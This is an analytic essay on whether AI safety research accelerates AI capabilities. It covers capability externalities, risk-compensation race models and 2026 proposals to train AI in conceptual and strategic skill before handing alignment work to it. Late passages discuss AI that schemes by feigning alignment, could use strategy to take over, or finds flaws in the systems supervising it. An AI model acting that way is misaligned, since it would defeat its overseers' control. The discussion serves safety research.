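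X could be much higher than 0.11 for several reasons. A discovery may attract investors and rivals, and so speed up progress by more than the labour that went into it would suggest. Governments could have used the lost time to pass laws or negotiate treaties. Time may also become more valuable as dangerous AI gets closer. But X is lower if other people were about to make the same discovery, or if progress later slows down to compensate. Christiano also thinks the acceleration is small, and estimates that it would be under 1% even if safety researchers ignored the problem.

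Serial time could raise X the most. Christiano's rule gives every lost month the same weight, but in Soares's model with a fixed date, losing two years is fatal if powerful AI is 26 years away and harmless if it is 40 years away. The two approaches are closer when the date is uncertain. In the example with a 20-year range, each lost year reduces the chance of finishing the chains by five percentage points, so a constant weight works well for small changes. Soares's objection then amounts to saying that X is very large for projects that do parallel work, and someone who accepts Christiano's formula can agree with his conclusion.

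### Hendrycks's stricter rule

Hendrycks agrees that what ultimately matters is the balance between safety and capabilities, but he does not want researchers to decide by estimating that balance for their own projects. Many employers similarly ban employees from accepting gifts from suppliers. Most gifts would do no harm, but employees judge their own cases poorly, so a simple ban works better than asking each of them to weigh the effects.

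For AI researchers, Hendrycks gives four reasons: the effects are uncertain, making models more powerful brings large rewards, companies compete, and people persuade themselves that what they want to do is right. Modest bias can reverse the answer. If X is 3, Christiano's project with 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities has a value of 10 − 3 = 7. If the researchers overestimated the safety gain fourfold, the actual value is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. Mistakes of that size are easy to make when the benefit concerns AI systems that do not exist yet. One commenter on LessWrong complained that researchers get away with saying "trust me I'm making the right utility calculations".

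Hendrycks therefore proposes that safety researchers aim for minimal effects on general capabilities. His 2022 paper with Mazeika presents this as the more cautious version of their advice to improve the balance between safety and capabilities. They reason that safety research should improve safety by more than would have happened by default. Hendrycks's example is adversarial robustness, a model's resistance to inputs designed to fool it. Improving it currently tends to lower accuracy on ordinary images. If it ever became the best way to raise that accuracy, many capabilities researchers would start working on it, and he thinks safety researchers should then work on something else.

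Researchers can sometimes keep a project's aim and change its method. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest teaching models about things people value for their own sake, such as friendship and knowledge, instead of training them on people's preferences about everyday tasks. They also answer two common arguments for advancing capabilities on purpose. The first is that researchers need stronger models to study long-term dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems can be worked on now, and that other people will build the stronger models anyway. The second is that a well-meaning laboratory must stay ahead of its rivals. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that any laboratory could reliably keep a large lead, or that trying to do so would reduce risk more than spending the same resources on safety.

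Christiano thinks a rule against side effects would give up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays, and that the loss would far outweigh the gain. He said he had not seen anyone in the safety community offer a reasonable rough calculation that supported so much emphasis on capability externalities.

The rule's effect on safety research depends on what it forbids. If it covers everything that makes AI more valuable, Christiano is right that little practical work would survive. But Hendrycks does not count commercial value, and his rule permits research on adversarial robustness, honesty, transparency, detecting unusual inputs and finding hidden faults planted in a model. This narrower rule would prevent much less safety research than Christiano suggests, but also much less acceleration, because the permitted work can still help companies sell more AI.

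The rule is most convincing when a researcher can choose between two projects of similar value and only one raises general capabilities. It is hard to defend when the side effect is small and the project has no good substitute, and Hendrycks himself expects researchers will not always meet the standard. His advice to measure general capabilities before and after a change is useful even to people who reject the rule, since applying Christiano's formula requires the same information.

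### Intended and incidental advances

Soares made a simpler distinction in *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities* (2023). He asked people to stop advancing capabilities "directly and purposefully", for its own sake. He was not addressing alignment researchers who occasionally advance them as a "mournful negative externality", although he would make some of their trade-offs differently.

One reader objected that nobody reading the post would think of themselves as the villain, so everyone would claim the exemption. Another pointed out that many people openly regard faster progress as a benefit, and they at least know the request is for them. Soares admitted that some people who just want to do capabilities research will call it alignment.

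In the same discussion, a commenter gave a borderline example. ARC Evals, now called METR, had tested whether GPT-4 could act on its own, and OpenAI described the tests in its report on the model. The commenter thought this might have inspired AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model pursue a goal through many steps without supervision. Others were already building similar tools, so the commenter guessed that the tests had made at most a few weeks' difference, while their benefits seemed strong.

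The example shows why an exemption is needed, since a strict ban could have prevented valuable tests of dangerous abilities. It also shows the limits of judging by intentions, since work can speed up AI just as much by accident as on purpose. If the tests brought powerful AI closer by those few weeks, they hastened it about as much as Christiano estimates the release of ChatGPT did.

### Publishing, waiting and keeping quiet

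A researcher who expects a side effect can also change when the work happens and who hears about it. The table applies Christiano's formula to one project under four policies. The amounts of safety and acceleration are invented, based on the assumptions that waiting until others have the relevant capability reduces the safety gain, and that keeping the results private reduces it further but causes the least acceleration.

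| Policy | Safety | Acceleration | Value if X = 1 | Value if X = 10 | Value if X = 30 | Value if X = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do it now and publish | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 | −20 | −110 |
| Wait, then publish | 7 | 0.2 | 6.8 | 5 | 1 | −17 |
| Do it now and keep it private | 5 | 0.05 | 4.95 | 4.5 | 3.5 | −1 |
| Don't do it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each policy is best in one column. Refusing to do the work makes sense only when losing time is extremely damaging, because waiting or keeping the work secret usually removes most of the harm and keeps part of the benefit.

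Waiting makes sense for studies that many people can do in parallel once a stronger model is available, but much less for serial work, where delaying one step by two years delays every later step too. Someone who believes in the serial chains Soares describes should therefore start the theoretical work now, even at some risk of advancing capabilities, and postpone parallel work that would advance them.

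Researchers can begin serial work at once if they keep it secret. Soares wants both mainstream and unconventional researchers to be careful about publishing ideas that could make powerful AI arrive sooner. In *Request* he suggests a network of people from different organizations who try to understand how modern AI works and promise not to use what they learn to advance capabilities before they understand it. But outsiders can't correct mistakes in private work or build on it, which may make a serial chain longer. Some safety research is also of little use in private. For example, a test for dangerous abilities helps most when governments and other developers can read the results.

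A researcher who keeps an idea secret can still publish it later, but can't take it back once it's out. Bostrom made the same point about weapons technology, which is extremely hard to contain once many people know the secret. But when a company's researchers hide a technique from rivals, they don't hide it from the colleagues who train the company's next model.

Christiano would direct criticism at product launches instead. Anthropic kept its early assistant for research even though it believed that demonstrations would help it raise money, and he approves of that decision. He thinks critics should object when a laboratory deliberately generates excitement to gain an advantage, not when safety research makes a product workable. Alignment researchers rarely decide when their employer launches a product, though, so those who agree with Christiano have to ask about the employer's plans before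 taking the job.

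## Can cheaper safety make an AI race more dangerous?

Waiting or keeping results private can limit the harm from safety research that also improves capabilities. Neither precaution helps against risk compensation, in which the safety gain itself leads developers to take more risk.

In everyday life, risk compensation usually cancels only part of the benefit of a safety measure. A cyclist with a helmet may ride a little faster but is still safer overall. Modeling Cooperation, a group that studies competition between AI developers, thinks AI may be different because companies will take on more risk to beat their rivals. It adds that the problem is worse when the harm falls on outsiders and when nobody regulates the technology.

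### Fear and technology as limits

A toy model, invented for illustration rather than taken from the literature, shows when risk compensation matters. A developer chooses how capable a system to build, which we can call c. The probability of disaster is hc, where h is the danger that each unit of capability adds. The developer earns c if there is no disaster and nothing if there is one, so its expected payoff is

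c(1 − hc).

Extra capability raises this payoff at first, then lowers it as disaster becomes more likely. The best choice is c = 1/(2h), which makes the probability of disaster h × 1/(2h), or 50%, whatever the value of h. The 50% figure is only a result of this simple payoff. If safety researchers halve h, the developer doubles c and the risk stays the same.

Now suppose nobody yet knows how to build a system as capable as the developer would like. The developer builds the best system it can, and halving h halves the risk, because the developer can't respond by building anything more powerful.

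A developer may also lose something in a disaster beyond the payoff it hoped for, such as its existing business. If that loss is L, the best choice is c = (1 − hL)/(2h) and the risk is (1 − hL)/2, which rises as h falls. The table shows what happens in each case when h falls from 0.01 to 0.005.

| What limits the developer | Capability before and after | Risk before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing the payoff | 50 → 100 | 50% → 50% |
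| Technology, which allows no more than 20 | 20 → 20 | 20% → 10% |
| Fear at first, then technology, which allows no more than 60 | 50 → 60 | 50% → 30% |
| Fear of losing the payoff and a further 50 | 25 → 75 | 25% → 37.5% |

Safety research leads the developer with the most to lose to take more risk. This developer had been building something modest because of the danger, and the research removes much of that reason. The developer still takes less risk than one with nothing further to lose.

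The effect of a safety improvement depends on whether fear or technology is holding developers back. Since 2022, technology and money have probably limited the leading developers more than fear has, which makes safety research less likely to have made the race more dangerous. Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model suggests that caution has begun to matter too. If researchers developed a safety method that companies trusted, some companies might end such delays.

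### Adding a rival

The toy model has only one developer. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) consider several in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*. They begin by imagining that safety researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company and government about it. They then ask why the systems that companies release a few years later might be as risky as before the discovery.

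In the model, each company chooses between safety and performance. A company that accepts more risk can expect a more capable system if it avoids a disaster. The breakthrough makes systems of any given performance safer, but it also lets companies build riskier systems to outcompete their rivals, which can cancel the entire safety gain.

However, companies can't always buy more performance. Modeling Cooperation, which built the web app with Trager, describes a "performance boundary" beyond which further improvement is prohibitively expensive. Companies that care little about safety may already be at this boundary, in which case any safety improvement reduces the risk. Companies that care somewhat about safety stop short of it. A small safety improvement may only encourage them to increase performance, while a large enough one takes them to the boundary, and the rest of the improvement lowers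 the risk. In the toy model with a performance limit of 60, reducing h from 0.01 to 0.0083 doesn't lower the risk, but any further reduction does.

Modeling Cooperation says that, in the model, the breakthrough can leave the world in more danger than before only if the improvement works at every level of performance and the rule that determines who wins the race takes a particular mathematical form. It considers both conditions restrictive and the result "highly unlikely to apply in practice". The model also leaves out the possibility that safer systems help researchers push the performance boundary outwards. If they did, companies at the boundary would also offset some of the safety gain.

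Two of the same researchers later published the equations of a similar race. In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (computing for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing for safety)^α / performance^θ.

A and B measure how productive each kind of spending is, while α and β measure how quickly the results grow with spending. θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance improves. "Safety" means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a safety of 1.5 gives a probability of 1.5/2.5, or 60%. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster, and every developer pays for its computing whatever happens.

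Jensen and colleagues mainly study the price of computing, but a safety breakthrough corresponds to a higher A in their model. In an invented example, two identical developers have α and β at ½, θ at 1 and A/B at 0.75. Only the winner can cause a disaster, and the developers' only loss from a disaster is the prize. The table shows the effect of doubling A.

| | Before | After, if spending stayed the same | After both developers adjust |
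|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer's spending on performance | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.029 |
| Each developer's spending on safety | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.055 |
| Probability of disaster | 40% | 25% | 33% |

The developers undo about half of the safety gain by nearly doubling their spending on performance. They spend more because the prize is more likely to survive and extra performance endangers it less. Neither gains an advantage, since both do the same thing. The breakthrough is still worth having in this case, but anyone who assumed that the developers wouldn't change their spending would think it twice as valuable as it is.

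### Helping the more careful developer

A government or a cloud provider could sell cheap computing to a developer that takes safety seriously, instead of making safety cheaper for everyone. Jensen and colleagues studied when this works. They solved the model numerically for many combinations of parameter values and kept the patterns that held in all of them, so their results are not mathematical proofs.

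A large enough subsidy to one developer can make the risk arbitrarily small, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy may increase the risk by intensifying the race. Even the result for large subsidies assumes that developers care only about winning. A developer that also valued performance for its own sake would relax less once it was ahead.

The definition of a careful developer also matters. Jensen and colleagues first define it as one that believes safety is hard to achieve. If its rival thinks safety is trivially easy, and only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the careful developer. When their beliefs are closer, doing so often makes things worse. If the loser can cause a disaster too, even a large difference in beliefs does not guarantee that the careful developer is the better one to subsidise.

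Under a second definition, the careful developer is the one that would lose more in a disaster. For many of the model's parameter values, it is then better to subsidise the reckless developer. The careful one will not cut many corners in any case, while the reckless one responds more strongly to competitive pressure and so improves more when a subsidy relieves that pressure.

In the model, moderate help for a moderately careful developer has the least predictable effect. This is awkward for people who support a company because it is somewhat more careful than its rivals, which is a common reason for working at Anthropic or investing in it. But the help in the model is computing power, which the developer may use to improve performance, so it is better to provide a technique that is useful only for safety.

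### The race models of 2026

Economists published several models of AI races in 2026. Most are about when companies slow down or release a system, and relate only indirectly to safety research.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that advance a dangerous technology until they decide to stop for good. A disaster would wipe out both firms' profits, and the danger ends once both have stopped. The paper's main model does not include safety research, but it does show that the firms may carry the technology further when it is less dangerous.

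In one of their examples, a firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own technology advances. The danger at time t is λ₀e^(κt), so it starts at λ₀ and grows at a rate κ. If each firm can see at once when the other stops, both stop when the danger has risen to α, because going on would then cost more than it earns. That happens at

t = ln(α/λ₀) / κ.

The danger accumulated by the time the firms stop is (α − λ₀)/κ, which is larger when λ₀ is smaller. With α at 0.5, κ at 0.4 and λ₀ at 0.2, the firms stop at time 2.3, and the probability of a disaster by then is 53%. If safety research halves λ₀ to 0.1, they stop at time 4.0 and the probability rises to 63%. This happens because the firms always stop at the same level of danger, but with safer technology they take longer to reach it and face some danger throughout.

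As in the toy model, a technological limit reverses the result. If the firms could not go beyond the level they reached at time 2.3, halving λ₀ would reduce the probability of disaster from 53% to 31%.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped. Here the danger is constant at λ, which is greater than α. The firms may get stuck in a race that ends in certain disaster unless the news arrives at a rate above

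rα / (λ − α + β),

where r is the rate at which firms discount future profits and β the rate at which a rival's progress erodes them. With r at 0.1, α at 0.5 and β at 0.25, the average delay must be under 15 periods if λ is 1, but under 10 if λ is 0.75. A less dangerous technology makes a firm less willing to stop first, so the firms need faster news of each other's decisions.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that risk disaster only when their technology is ahead of a safety threshold, which stands for things such as the state of alignment research. The threshold rises at a fixed rate that is slower than the firms' top speed. If exceeding it is not very dangerous, both firms may race at full speed, and they cannot sustain an agreement to stay level with the threshold. This remains true even when the threshold rises almost as fast as the technology can advance.

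Faster safety research still makes such a race less dangerous, so it can be well worth doing even if it fails to stop the race. Suppose that technology advances by one unit a year. After ten years it is five units ahead of a threshold that rises by half a unit a year, but only one unit ahead of a threshold that rises by 0.9. If the danger is proportional to the gap, the firms have accumulated a fifth as much danger in the second case.

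*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to release an AI system. A firm can release immediately, which gives it an advantage in the market, or wait a period and run tests. Each system may turn out to be unsafe, and the firm would pay for only part of the harm. When the probability of an unsafe system is high, neither firm releases early. At lower probabilities, competition can lead both to release earlier than they would if they maximized their joint profit, which Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom.

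Research that makes systems safer could thus lead firms to release immediately instead of waiting for test results. Suppose that 20% of systems are unsafe and that both firms wait for tests that catch three-quarters of the unsafe ones. The chance that a firm releases an unsafe system is then 5%. If research reduces the share of unsafe systems to 10% and the firms respond by releasing immediately, that chance doubles to 10%. Choi and colleagues find that more accurate tests can make a race to the bottom either more or less likely. Their model lets firms withdraw an unsafe system after the first period, so it fits recoverable accidents better than a permanent loss of control.

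Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, examine how companies divide their resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. They discuss policies such as mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public project, but not cheaper safety technology. Their closest result is that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can raise or lower the risk depending on how many companies are competing. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, extra resources may improve safety when there are few companies, because each can put more into safety as well as speed.

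Cheaper safety also frees resources, so it might similarly help in a market with few companies and add to the danger in a crowded one. The comparison is imperfect, because each dollar would also buy more safety.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The companies choose how much of their computing to spend on improving capabilities, but the share for safety research is fixed at 5%. If they race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Raising every company's safety share to 25% while the race continues reduces that probability to 53.6%, whereas a common rule that slows all three reduces it to 4.1%.

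The 75% is a judgment by the AI Futures Project that Gan uses as an illustration. Under the common rule, the period would last 69 months. Because he fixes the safety share, his model can't be used to test whether companies would cut their own safety work if safety became cheaper. It does suggest that even five times as much safety research is a poor substitute for slowing down. He makes a similar point about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. Its audits may encourage safety work, but in his model they do not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster.

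### Releases that would not otherwise have happened

Safety research might also lead a company to release a system it would otherwise have kept back, even without a race. Such research weakens the two main reasons companies have not to release a powerful AI. The AI may fail too badly to sell, like a cleaning robot that sometimes kills a baby, or the people in charge may fear that it will kill them too.

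Safety research that leads a company to release a system can be harmful if the company accepts more risk than it should. A company that weighs only its own losses might accept a 5% chance of catastrophe, even though it would accept far less if it also counted everyone else's losses. Suppose its new system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the company does not release it. Safety researchers then reduce the chance to 4%, and the company releases it. The system is five times safer, but its release has raised the risk to the world from zero to 4%.

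The argument is strongest if alignment is very hard, the company doesn't realize this, and AI systems seem safe until they suddenly become dangerous. Safety researchers would then fix the faults that customers notice in weak systems, and the company would take its good safety record as evidence that the next, much stronger system is safe. Without the research, early accidents might have kept the weak systems off the market and warned people of the danger in time.

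One reply is that harm may increase gradually with the size of the flaw in an AI's goals. If an AI whose goals are slightly wrong does slightly less good, and one whose goals are badly wrong does great damage, then each improvement reduces the damage even if nobody achieves perfect safety. Companies would also see problems grow from one system to the next instead of meeting them all at once. The argument about releases depends on harm rising more sharply, so that even a small flaw could do great damage.

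The argument is also weak because it assumes that the risk would have stayed at zero without the research. If a less cautious company was about to release a similar system with a 20% chance of catastrophe, and it adopts the same safety method, the research reduces the risk to the world from 20% to 4%. The research does harm only for as long as everyone would otherwise have held back from releasing such a system.

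Companies may also ignore catastrophic risk entirely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains how this could happen even when the danger is enormous. If a catastrophe would hurt every competitor equally, whoever caused it, the potential loss doesn't affect a company's decision about when to release its system, because the company faces that loss either way. Suppose a company expects a 10% chance of catastrophe whether it releases a system or leaves that to a rival. Its choice affects only who wins the market, so it goes ahead. Dziuda gives much the same explanation for why companies in the AGI model keep racing when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. They would suffer in a catastrophe anyway, so they may as well try to win.

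If the danger never held the companies back, fear won't stop the race, but reducing the danger won't encourage them to go further either, so the world keeps the whole safety gain. However, the cancellation works only if a company thinks its own restraint makes no difference. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm can end the danger by stopping if its rival then stops too, so the firms do respond to the risk. Real companies also bear some losses alone, such as lawsuits and lost customers, and they have more reason to respond to those.

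### People in a laboratory race

Direct evidence about how people behave in such races is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked them to play companies competing to develop a technology. In each round, both players chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and usually paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, much more than anyone could expect to earn from the rounds.

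A winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Lowering the maximum is rather like a safety breakthrough, because it makes each Unsafe choice less dangerous. The table gives the results for the 338 people in the main analysis. The last column is the product of the first two.

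| Maximum risk | Share of choices that were Unsafe | Average risk of a setback for a player who won |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 6.4% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 33% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 51% |

People chose Unsafe somewhat more often when it was less dangerous, but this offset very little of the safety gain. If the 10% group had behaved like the 90% group, its average risk would have been 5.6% instead of 6.4%.

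Even this small difference is uncertain. Fernández Domingos and Han planned to compare only the 60% and 90% groups, which behaved almost identically. They added the 10% group later. South Africans made up 69% of that group, compared with 23% of the 60% group. In a simple comparison, the 10% group differs from each of the others by a statistically significant amount, but the difference is no longer significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitudes to risk.

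The design also left little room for risk compensation. Players could move at most one and a half steps a round, so even a player in the 10% group who always chose Unsafe faced only a 10% risk. This resembles the toy model with a technological limit, where safety improvements work well. An experiment that let people go as fast as they liked would be a harder test. The setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hurt outsiders.

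Players responded more to each other than to the level of risk. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if their opponent had chosen it in the previous round. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though the evidence for that was weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against treating them as causal.

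If AI companies behave the same way, it matters who gets a new safety method. A company that kept the method to itself could use it to move faster at no extra risk, and its rivals might then speed up without the method's protection. The previous section's case for keeping some safety research private is therefore weaker for methods that mainly reduce risk and do little for capabilities.

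## Should safety researchers improve the AI skills that alignment research needs?

In most cases so far, safety researchers have advanced capabilities by accident, but in 2026 some proposed improving a few deliberately. They expect AI systems to do much of the alignment research, so they want those systems to become good at the hardest parts of it before they become much better at everything else. Improvement in the chosen skills would be intended, so the externality would be any other capabilities that improve along with them.

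### Redwood's plan for handing over the work

Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny set out the most detailed version in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published in February 2026 by Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization. By deferring, they mean letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building aligned successors, handling outside dangers such as a reckless rival, and deciding strategy. They consider this hugely risky and would much prefer to buy more time, but they think it may be the best option left if developers are in a rush.

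In that case they want developers to hand over to AI that is only slightly more capable than the work requires. Weaker AI is easier to supervise and less likely to scheme, that is, to pretend to be aligned while pursuing its own goals. Besides technical ability, the work requires good judgment on confusing conceptual questions, foresight about safety problems, and sound strategic decisions where feedback is poor or absent.

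Companies have less reason to train AI in strategic judgment and the other skills alignment research needs than in coding, because customers soon notice a broken program but may not notice a bad strategic judgment for years. AI could therefore become excellent at building stronger AI while still poor at the thinking that alignment needs. Developers would then have to wait for an even more powerful model before handing alignment research over to AI, and that model would be more likely to scheme.

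Suppose AI will be able to automate safety research in month 22 and overpower its developers in month 24. Safety researchers then have two months of full AI help. If better conceptual training moves the first date to month 16 and the second to month 23, they have seven months. If it makes both dates six months earlier, they still have two months of full AI help, and researchers whose work does not depend on AI have six months less to do it.

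Greenblatt and Stastny accept that "some general acceleration might be unavoidable", but they do not recommend making AI generally more useful, which they say would clearly speed up progress. They suggest training models on subjects such as forecasting, which need judgment similar to that used in conceptual work but have answers people can score, and then checking which subjects improve conceptual work. One test they propose is whether a model can reproduce safety organizations' unpublished research.

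According to a sympathetic summary of the argument, the benefit also depends on the company responding to a model's better thinking by training a smaller model than it otherwise would have. If the company instead keeps training until a fixed date, it gets a model that is just as powerful and better at strategy, which makes the model more dangerous if it is scheming.

Redwood's conceptual reasoning team has already built a test of decision theory with 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld. According to Epoch AI, 407 of the questions have objectively correct answers. These cover situations such as an AI choosing how to act when copies of it face the same choice. The other 130 are about a model's attitudes. In its Conceptual Reasoning Index, described on a research blog run by Anthropic, the team leaves out those 130 so that a model can't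 raise its score by taking a side.

The team's other main test measures whether a model can judge an argument when experts disagree about the conclusion. According to Epoch AI, it contains 560 short statements of a position, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 expert ratings. A model scores well if its ratings correlate with the experts'.

In an appeal on the fundraising website Manifund, the team argued that conceptual research helps safety more than it helps capabilities. It also reported "much interest from Anthropic" in its data. That interest is good news for anyone who wants developers to use the work, but it also means one of the companies advancing AI fastest sees some value in it.

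### Wei Dai's version

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI risk for many years, wants to improve a different skill, strategic judgment. In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, he suggests that AI with this skill might recognize that it is not yet good enough at alignment or philosophy to build stronger AI safely. It could then help people arrange a pause.

Dai previously hoped to improve AI's philosophical ability, but he worries that this is too hard. Strategy, like philosophy, offers little feedback, but its aim is clearer, and it builds on ordinary planning skills that developers already know how to train. He would rather AI advise and persuade people than refuse on its own to do capabilities research, because a company could treat refusal as a fault and train it away.

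He warns that his plan could backfire if the AI is misaligned, because better strategy would help it take over. One reader objected that plenty of people already understand the danger and still can't get the world to coordinate. The same reader expected AI systems to succeed in refusing to improve themselves mainly where they had already taken power. Another feared that companies would train models to underestimate the risk. A third expected strategic skill to rise with general ability anyway, and thought more deliberate work was needed on ways for rival companies and governments to verify and trust an AI's advice.

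That last reply matters for externalities because, if strategic skill will arrive without help, an outsider who works on it adds little to either safety or danger. Dai needs this skill to arrive before AI becomes much better at research, but he does not show that a small group could change which comes first.

### The case against

Later in 2026, a critic on LessWrong argued against all proposals of this kind. The critic thought they were unnecessarily risky because other work looked equally promising, but did not claim to know that they would do net harm.

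The critic mainly worried that the same weaknesses in AI models hold back both alignment and capabilities research. Today's models judge evidence poorly, struggle with vague conceptual problems and become unreliable when nobody can check the answer. A model without these faults would be better at designing new architectures as well as at alignment. *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, an earlier essay, was more hopeful about this overlap. It argued that if the most likely route to disaster is "slop", or AI research that looks right but is wrong, then alignment and capabilities researchers both want to get rid of it.

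Even a method for improving one narrow skill might be used more widely, as chain-of-thought prompting was when it led to reasoning models. If someone finds a way to draw out a model's philosophical ability, a company could try the same method on its AI research assistants.

Faster progress would also hurt work that AI can't speed up. For example, the critic said that people trying to get a bill through Congress would gain little from using the AI of six months later, while an AI company would gain a great deal. One commenter replied that AIs that are better at research would also produce more alignment work before it is too late. Both can be right, because AI can speed up research but not the legislative schedule. People who rely mainly on laws or a pause should therefore think worse of the proposal than people who rely mainly on technical research.

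The critic's last objection was that the real obstacle may be trust rather than skill. Developers still can't reliably stop models from flattering users or breaking their own rules. People can't rely on alignment research from a model they don't trust, however clever it is, so the critic would rather work on trust directly. One suggestion was to make models less able to tell when they are being tested.

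This objection concerns a gap that Redwood left deliberately. Greenblatt and Stastny assume for most of their essay that someone has already dealt with scheming. They also think schemers would account for most of the remaining risk at a careful developer with months to spare. Conceptual skill is therefore useful only alongside progress on scheming, which is a harder problem, though it makes scheming less of a problem if it lets developers hand over to weaker models.

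The longest reply came from someone who had worked on the decision theory test, probably Oesterheld, who argued that current models are aligned enough for extra skill to be useful, and that Claude Opus 5.5 is already much more helpful with alignment experiments than Opus 4.1. This is persuasive for experiments that people can check, but weaker for the conceptual work at issue, where a subtly misleading argument may look just like an honest mistake.

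### Can philosophy improve without everything else?

The critic also accused supporters of inconsistency. Some say conceptual reasoning is easy to improve because companies neglect it. But when asked about side effects, they say companies have spent so much on AI that outsiders are unlikely to find anything new. The critic found it hard to reconcile these two claims with the view that alignment and capabilities research need overlapping skills. If outsiders could easily discover how to improve the shared skills, companies could too.

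The defender answered with the example of Ainu, a language with very few living speakers. One of those speakers could teach models to debate ethics in Ainu without making them any better at ethics, because the models can already debate ethics in English. In the same way, philosophy may need some skills that mathematics and programming do not.

A small calculation shows how the three beliefs can fit together. Suppose that general reasoning accounts for 80% of a model's score in philosophy, and a skill found only in philosophy for the other 20%. Companies have raised general reasoning to 70 out of 100, but the special skill is still at 10. The model's score is

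0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 10 = 58.

Raising the special skill to 60 raises the score to 68 without changing general reasoning. The skills overlap heavily, and companies have already made the easy gains in the shared part, but outsiders can still make rapid progress in the rest. The charge of inconsistency therefore fails logically. It would hold if the missing skill were careful reasoning about questions that have no checkable answer, because companies want that skill too.

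There is some evidence that the special part exists. While working on the decision theory questions, the defender sometimes saw Claude Sonnet 3.5 or 3.7 choose an action on the grounds that zero is greater than one. The defender did not remember those models making such blunders on other subjects. The models seemed able to do the arithmetic but failed to apply it to a strange topic, and a few examples might have fixed that. However, those models were old by 2026, and such easy gains may not last.

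The two also disagreed about how much training on one subject improves a model's performance on others. The critic cited cases where training on logic puzzles had made models better at mathematics. The defender had heard from capabilities researchers that small amounts of training usually do not carry over far, and that philosophy datasets were too different from customers' tasks to help much. The defender considered step-by-step reasoning an exception, but admitted to not being an expert.

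They disagreed less about new training techniques, which the defender agreed tend to spread. That is one reason to work on data instead, for example by recording philosophers' discussions or adapting an existing technique to philosophical questions. The defender also thought companies had a better way to make models inventive at mathematics or AI research. When a computer can check results, a company can generate a huge number of attempts and reward the rare brilliant one. In philosophy, nobody can reliably identify the brilliant attempt, so a method designed for philosophy would be a poor choice for tasks with checkable answers.

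This is a good reason to prefer datasets, but it doesn't address all of the critic's concerns. A computer can check whether a finished architecture works, but trying each idea on a large model is expensive. A model that is better at judging which ideas to test could save a company much of that expense. Researchers could test for this effect by training a model on the philosophical data and checking whether it also gets better at choosing machine-learning experiments.

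The defender was more worried about a danger that the critic had not raised. Some skills that would help an AI take over, such as finding flaws in the systems that supervise it, are very different from anything companies are trying to train. Because nobody else is working on these skills, a small group could advance them a lot. This risk applies to Redwood's own test of arguments, which includes AI safety among its subjects. A model that gets better at spotting weak arguments for a safeguard may also get better at finding safeguards it could defeat.

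### The argument from opportunity cost

More broadly, the defender objected that the critic had listed downsides without weighing them against benefits. Someone can always name another project that lacks a particular side effect, but choosing it may mean giving up a much more valuable one, as Christiano had also argued.

The same reasoning supports a different objection to some projects. Much of alignment research is ordinary engineering, such as writing experiments and running them efficiently. The defender advises safety researchers not to train AI for those tasks, mainly because companies already work so hard on them that the researchers' effort would be wasted.

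An invented example shows how the sizes compare. Suppose that 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety. A safety researcher spends a year on a project that accidentally contributes a tenth as much to capabilities as a capabilities researcher would. If progress grows with the number of researchers as slowly as Christiano assumed, with 10% more people adding 3%, the time lost to the whole safety field is

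1,000 × 0.31 × 0.1 / 10,000 = 0.0031 researcher-years,

or about one day of one person's work. The researcher should then choose this project over one with no side effects if it is even slightly better for safety.

The answer changes if the project has a small chance of producing an important general technique. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it helps capabilities as much as 1,000 extra capabilities researchers would in a year. Progress that year would be 3% faster, and the 1,000 safety researchers would lose a total of 30 researcher-years. At a 1% chance, the expected loss is 0.3 researcher-years, or nearly four months of one person's work. The loss from the rare breakthrough is about a hundred times the loss from the routine side effect.

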